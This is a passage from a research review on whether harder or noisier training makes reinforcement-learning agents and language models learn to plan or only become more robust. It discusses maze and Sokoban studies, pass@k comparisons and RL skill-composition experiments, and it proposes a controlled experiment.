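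The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the world model, because the agents differed in their networks, their learning rates and how they reused experience. The researchers trained each agent three times without tuning its settings, so a better-tuned PPO agent might have learned the same rule. They tested the agents on the same four maps they had trained them on.

### Where planning pays

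Mugan and MacIver's simulations of prey and predators help identify which foraging decisions reward planning and which need only a simple rule. In the 2020 version, planning helped only with the long visual range that animals have on land, and it helped most in savanna-like landscapes with clusters of open and closed ground.

The earlier version, *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), looks at where in a landscape planning's advantage over habit comes from. Habit did as well as planning in open spaces, where the successful routes mostly ran along the walls, and in dense clutter, where only one or two routes were possible. With a medium amount of clutter, the prey had to leave cover and cross open ground at some point, and planning gave it an advantage there.

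They then built prey that mostly acted from habit but switched to planning when their next step led from a poorly connected area into a well-connected one. These prey acted from habit 75–85% of the time, and their survival rate was only 9% lower than that of prey that always planned, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So an agent may need to plan at only a few points, even in a landscape that rewards planning.

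These simulations measure how much planning helps. They don't show that an agent would learn to plan, because the researchers programmed the planner and took the habits from its successful runs. They do suggest why a harder world might fail to teach planning. If planning matters only at a few moments, training has few chances to reward it.

### A shortcut that is usually closed

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Liu and Borisyuk (2024), tests how often an opportunity has to arise before an agent learns to use it. The idea came from a study in which people from Padua, which has winding streets, took more shortcuts in a maze than people from Salt Lake City, which has a regular street grid.

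The agents had to reach a hidden target at the end of a corridor. They could always get there by going the long way around. In some episodes, they could also go through a gap in the middle of the corridor's wall. In the others, a pink panel closed the gap. Each agent trained with a fixed probability that the gap would be open.

All the agents quickly learned the long route. Those trained with the gap open in at least 30% of episodes ended up using it almost every time it was open. Those trained with it open in only 10% used it about half the time. Liu and Borisyuk think these agents might have caught up if they had trained longer.

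The argument for heuristics predicts this result. The long route works in every episode, so an agent that always takes it still gets its reward, but later. The less often the gap is open, the less the agent gains by learning to use it. But taking the shortcut doesn't require planning either, since the agent could learn to go through the gap whenever it sees no pink panel. The experiment varied how often the shortcut was open, not how many steps ahead the agent had to look.

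Liu and Borisyuk also report signs that the agents represented their intended route. Before an agent reached the corridor, the overall pattern of activity in its network differed depending on whether it would take the shortcut or the long way, and this difference grew during training. To check that this wasn't just because the agents were behaving differently, Liu and Borisyuk ran every agent's network through the same recorded sequences of actions, and the difference still grew.

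But that control weakens the case for intention. The networks hadn't chosen the recorded actions, so their activity couldn't have reflected their own plans to take those routes. They may have learned to recognize from the view and the direction of travel which way a path was heading. That could be as useful for following a familiar route as for planning, and without interventions we can't tell which the networks used it for.

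### A task where stored values fail

The best evidence that a navigation task can produce a planning circuit comes from much smaller worlds. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex plans with a circuit called a spacetime attractor. The circuit has a separate map of the environment for each future step. Each location on a map excites the locations on the next map that are reachable in one move, while locations on the same map suppress each other. Given the agent's position and the expected rewards, the activity settles into a path that collects a lot of reward. The circuit evaluates many paths in parallel rather than one at a time.

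The same researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks to see whether they would learn this circuit by themselves. The networks moved around a maze of 16 squares for up to six steps, in one of three tasks:

- In the static task, the goal stayed in one place during each attempt.
- In the moving task, the goal followed a path, and the network had to intercept it.
- In the reward-landscape task, every square had a new random reward at every step, and the network had to collect as much as possible.

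The networks trained on the reward landscape learned something very close to the proposed circuit. Before the first move, probes could read each future location from the networks' activity, even for starting squares that the probes hadn't trained on. The networks' weights also contained a world model, in that the connections between the maps for consecutive steps matched the layout of the maze with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other mazes.

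The researchers also intervened by strongly stimulating one location on a second, slightly worse path. The network's entire plan switched to that path, including steps they hadn't stimulated, and returned to the better path when they stopped. This shows that the steps of the plan depend on each other, although the researchers didn't measure whether the network's moves changed too.

Networks trained on the two simpler tasks didn't reliably learn such plans, and they failed on the reward landscape. Networks trained on the reward landscape could also do the simpler tasks, but they needed larger weights and more activity. The static task has only 240 combinations of starting square and goal, few enough for a network to store an answer for each. When the rewards change at every step, neither a list of answers nor a single value for each square is enough.

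This experiment comes close to the one missing from the Sokoban research, because it varies the training task and then looks for plans inside the networks. Training on a harder task produced a different mechanism, not just a better score. The three tasks differed in the variety of problems and in whether the rewards stayed in place, but the longest possible path was the same in all of them. The result is therefore better evidence that networks learn to plan when simpler methods stop working than that they learn to plan when they have to look further ahead.

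The training signal was also far more informative than a reward. The networks learned by supervised training to reproduce an optimal agent's actions. The signal corrected each action separately and didn't specify how to represent the future, but over a whole attempt it supplied every step of the best plan. Training also penalized large weights and high activity.

The setup also encouraged the networks to plan early. They received the full schedule of rewards only before moving, so they had to remember either the schedule or a plan. In a variation where they could see the rewards throughout, they still represented the future, but only about four or five steps ahead.

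None of these networks had to find good actions by trial and error. On a reward landscape, an agent that looks only one step ahead would still do better than chance, so reinforcement learning might reach the same circuit gradually. The researchers expect it to give similar results but haven't tested this.

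## How to tell a robustness gain from a capability gain

Suppose a heuristic can solve 80% of the levels in a test set, and the other 20% need planning. An agent solves 80% of the heuristic levels and 10% of the planning levels, or 66% overall. After training on harder levels, it scores 78%. At least two different changes could produce that score:

| | Heuristic levels | Planning levels | Overall |
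|---|---|---|---|
| Before harder training | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| After, if the heuristic became more reliable | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| After, if the agent learned to plan | 80% | 70% | 78% |

The middle row shows a robustness gain, and the last row shows a capability gain. Planning is also hard to notice in the total score on a test set like this, because a 15-point gain on the heuristic levels raises the total as much as a 60-point gain on the planning levels.

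### Splitting the score by lookahead

The simplest way to tell the two apart is to report separate scores for levels that need different amounts of lookahead. If success rises mainly on the levels that need the most lookahead, the agent has probably gained a new capability. But a heuristic could produce the same result if those levels share a cue, for example if the right first push in most of them is away from the nearest target.

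Long tasks also make robustness gains look like capability gains. Suppose an agent already has the right method but makes a mistake on 10% of its steps, and any mistake fails the task. It completes 59% of 5-step tasks and 12% of 20-step tasks. If training cuts its mistakes to 2% of steps, those figures rise to 90% and 67%. The 20-step result looks like a new ability, although the agent is only making fewer mistakes. One way to check is to test whether a single change in the error rate explains the results at every length. It doesn't if success jumps on long tasks but stays the same on short ones.

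### Traps and deeper problems

Experimenters can also build tasks on which a known heuristic gives the wrong answer. The U-shaped wall, for example, traps an agent that always steps toward its goal. An agent that passes isn't relying on that heuristic alone, but it may be using another one, as the wall follower does. An agent that fails may still have found the right answer, since Leela sometimes found a winning sacrifice and then chose another move.

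If a network solves problems deeper than any it saw in training, it can't be relying on stored answers. It could still be using a general rule such as wall following, which works in a pocket of any depth. Lookahead may also fail to extend far beyond the depths used in training. The network that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could manage only 14.

A longer problem also isn't always deeper. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Both (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) and 2 × (5 + (6 + 1)) make 24 from four numbers, but the second has one more level of nesting. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers and with nesting patterns they hadn't seen. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions first and remained weak on ones nested to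 the right, like the second example. Grouping scores only by how many numbers a problem has would have hidden this difference.

### Thinking steps and interventions

If thinking steps help, as they did in Sokoban, the network can use extra computation on the same problem. That rules out a simple wall follower, but some heuristics also take several rounds to compute. For example, a network might need several rounds to work out which box is closest to a target. A network without memory can't benefit from thinking steps, even if it plans.

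Interventions, in which researchers edit a network's internal state and watch how its behavior changes, give the best evidence that an agent uses a plan. But an agent that just follows a stored habitual route would also change course if researchers edited that route. A further test is to insert a plan with bad consequences and see whether the network rejects it, though a simple rule against obvious traps could also make it do so. To measure a gain, researchers would have to make the same edits before and after the harder training and compare how many moves ahead the edits work.

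### Performance in unfamiliar environments

An agent's score in its training environment is also a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents with reinforcement learning in one of four text environments, then tested them in the other three. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (laboratory tasks) and a version of Sokoban with one box.

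They estimated each environment's planning complexity from 128 attempts by the starting model. Their measure was the average length of an attempt, with a limit of 50 steps, and every failure counted as 50. To measure robustness across environments, they ranked the trained agents in each environment that was new to them and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The percentages in the table are success rates in the unfamiliar environments:

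| Trained on | Average attempt (steps) | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | – |
| SciWorld | 43.5 | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – | 3 |
| Sokoban | 44.0 | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% | 5 |
| WebShop | 33.9 | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 42.0 | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 8 |

The two environments with the longest attempts produced the most robust agents, but ALFWorld produced the least robust ones, even though its attempts were much longer than WebShop's. The rank correlation across the four environments is 0.6, and a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about one time in five. Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

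The measure of planning complexity mostly reflects how often the starting model failed. If the model solved Sokoban in about 14% of those 128 attempts, as it did in the main tests, failures contributed about 43 of the 44 steps. Successful attempts would have averaged about seven steps, compared with about 13 in ALFWorld. So a high score doesn't mean that a task needs long lookahead.

Success fell in all 12 unfamiliar pairings. Training in Sokoban or SciWorld did less damage to what the model could already do elsewhere, which is useful to know when choosing training environments but isn't evidence that the agents learned to plan.

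Liu and colleagues varied how much the agent had to read by adding irrelevant details to its observations in about half of its training attempts. They didn't vary planning complexity directly, because it is hard to change without changing the task. The extra details usually reduced the damage that training did to performance in other environments. An agent trained in WebShop with the extra details solved 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% without them. That was the only one of nine such pairings in which an agent did better than the starting model.

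Liu and colleagues also trained some agents to act without writing out any reasoning. One such agent solved 77.0% of tasks in ALFWorld, where it had trained, compared with 73.0% for an agent that reasoned. In WebShop, the agent without reasoning solved 0.8% of tasks and the other solved 15.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents without reasoning learn brittle patterns specific to their environment. But the agent also had to act without reasoning during the WebShop test, which may explain part of the gap.

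### Training with noise

Developers can make training environments harder by adding noise. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 environments. The developers analyzed how real environments are unreliable, then added similar faults to the training environments and gradually made the faults more complex. They report that the model became more robust under imperfect conditions.

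An agent shows a robustness gain if, for example, it finishes more tasks because it checks for tool errors and tries again, without looking any further ahead.

Meituan taught its model to plan separately, before reinforcement learning. It observed that existing data contains few examples of planning, so it made its own. Some examples showed how to break a problem into parts and choose a correct first action. Others offered several possible actions at each step, and the model learned to reason about them and pick one. This is intermediate supervision, so the finished model's planning can't be attributed to the noise or difficulty of its environments.

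### Success in at least one of many attempts

To see whether the new examples had expanded what the model could do, Meituan compared models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other:

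| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful if it gets only one attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared language models with copies trained further by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained copies did better on the first attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%,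 but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved on one benchmark, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its original version at every number of attempts.

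Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made these models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, which counts here as a robustness gain. Their results apply to the models and training methods of early 2025 and don't rule out that other training could produce a capability gain.

Whether a gain counts as robustness or capability also depends on $k$, the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. Training that raises its success rate to 90% would then usually look like a capability gain, even though the original model occasionally solved the problem.

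### Training models to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied with an artificial task that couldn't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. They taught a language model a set of functions that change strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to improve its predictions of their output. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles each letter, then $g(f(\text{ab}))$ is "bbaa".

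Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at single functions but didn't teach it to combine them. After reinforcement learning on simple combinations, the model could handle new and longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks on which the original model already does well.

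Other studies also suggest that practicing skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but models still usually failed problems that required two of them together. They scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model had to solve one problem and use its answer in the next. Training on chains of two problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46.4% to 73.7%.

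Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result from Yuan and colleagues. Their model had practiced two kinds of arithmetic problem but had never seen them chained together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement. When the examples the model practiced on beforehand included chains of two, the same training helped substantially. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues included simple combinations in their reinforcement learning, while this model trained only on chains of three or more at that stage.

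### Same starting point, harder problems

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested the effect of difficulty more directly. They used arithmetic on a small set of relabeled numbers, so the models couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. In some problems, the models had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, they were given the result and had to find the starting number. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated worked solutions of two to five steps, which went forward through the operations, backward from the end, or in a mix of both directions.

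Copies of each model then trained on problems of either two to five steps or six to nine steps, with a reward only for the right answer. The table shows their accuracy on new problems of six to nine steps:

| Approach in the examples | Problem asks for | Before | After 2–5 steps | After 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Starting number | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward | Result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
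| Forward | Starting number | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Forward | Result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Both | Starting number | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Both | Result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |

Harder training raised the backward model's overall score from 24.5% to 50.8%. All of the gain came from problems that suited the backward approach, and the model never developed the forward one. The model that had seen both approaches learned which to use for each problem. This is good evidence that harder problems can greatly strengthen an existing method without producing a new one, at least in a small model with 1,024 training problems.

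Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had varied difficulty over a wider range. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning, using 200,000 samples each, on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A solution counted only if every step and the answer were correct.

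None of the copies improved at 128 attempts (pass@128) on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which matches Yue and colleagues' finding. Training on 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had learned, raised pass@128 on harder problems, including ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard didn't reliably raise it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but occasionally succeeds.

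When a problem is beyond a model's limit, every attempt fails, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by finding problems near each model's limit and showing the model a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning, then repeating the process for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning or difficulty alone.

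### A new ability that isn't planning

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the best evidence that rewarding final answers can produce a new method. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right single letter. The model had too little writing space to reduce the harder strings one rule at a time.

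With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved none of the test problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning on a mix of 60% easy and 40% harder problems, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check every step. The model had learned to combine rules into a single step. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a".

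The model's earlier training still had to include several reductions in a row. When reductions were equally common but more scattered, the model didn't reliably develop the combined steps.

Solving problems that the original model couldn't solve in 1,024 attempts is strong evidence of a capability gain. But the model's new steps are shortcuts that skip intermediate ones. They are closer to learned rules than to planning, since the model can apply them without comparing possible futures. Pass@k can't distinguish learned rules from planning, because it counts newly solved problems without showing how the model solved them.

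### An experiment that would isolate difficulty

The experiment missing from the Sokoban research could follow Zhang and colleagues' design, which kept the model and the amount of training fixed while difficulty changed. Researchers would train copies of one network on equally large sets of levels:

- an easy set, in which every level needs little lookahead
- a hard-only set, in which every level needs a lot
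- a graded set, with levels from easy to hard
- a varied hard set, with as many different amounts of lookahead as the graded set but no easy levels

Comparing the graded set with the varied hard set would show whether the graded set helps because it contains easy levels or only because it is more varied. Board size, number of boxes and training time would be the same for every set. The reward should depend only on solving the level, with no points for individual boxes. A search program, not an earlier network's failures, should determine how much lookahead each level needs.

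A graded set has fewer hard levels than a hard-only set of the same size, which might explain any worse planning it produces. The experiment therefore also needs a smaller hard-only set with as many hard levels as the graded one. Each version needs several random starting points, since Saparov and colleagues found that identical training can succeed or fail depending on the starting point.

Researchers would then test all the networks on the same new levels, using the existing probes and interventions to measure how many pushes ahead each one plans. They should also compare the networks at points in training when they score equally on easy levels. Otherwise, one network might plan better only because it had learned more overall.

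If difficulty alone is enough, the networks trained only on hard problems should learn to plan further ahead than those trained on easy ones. If networks need easier problems to build on, only those trained on the graded set should learn to plan further ahead, while the hard-only networks stall.
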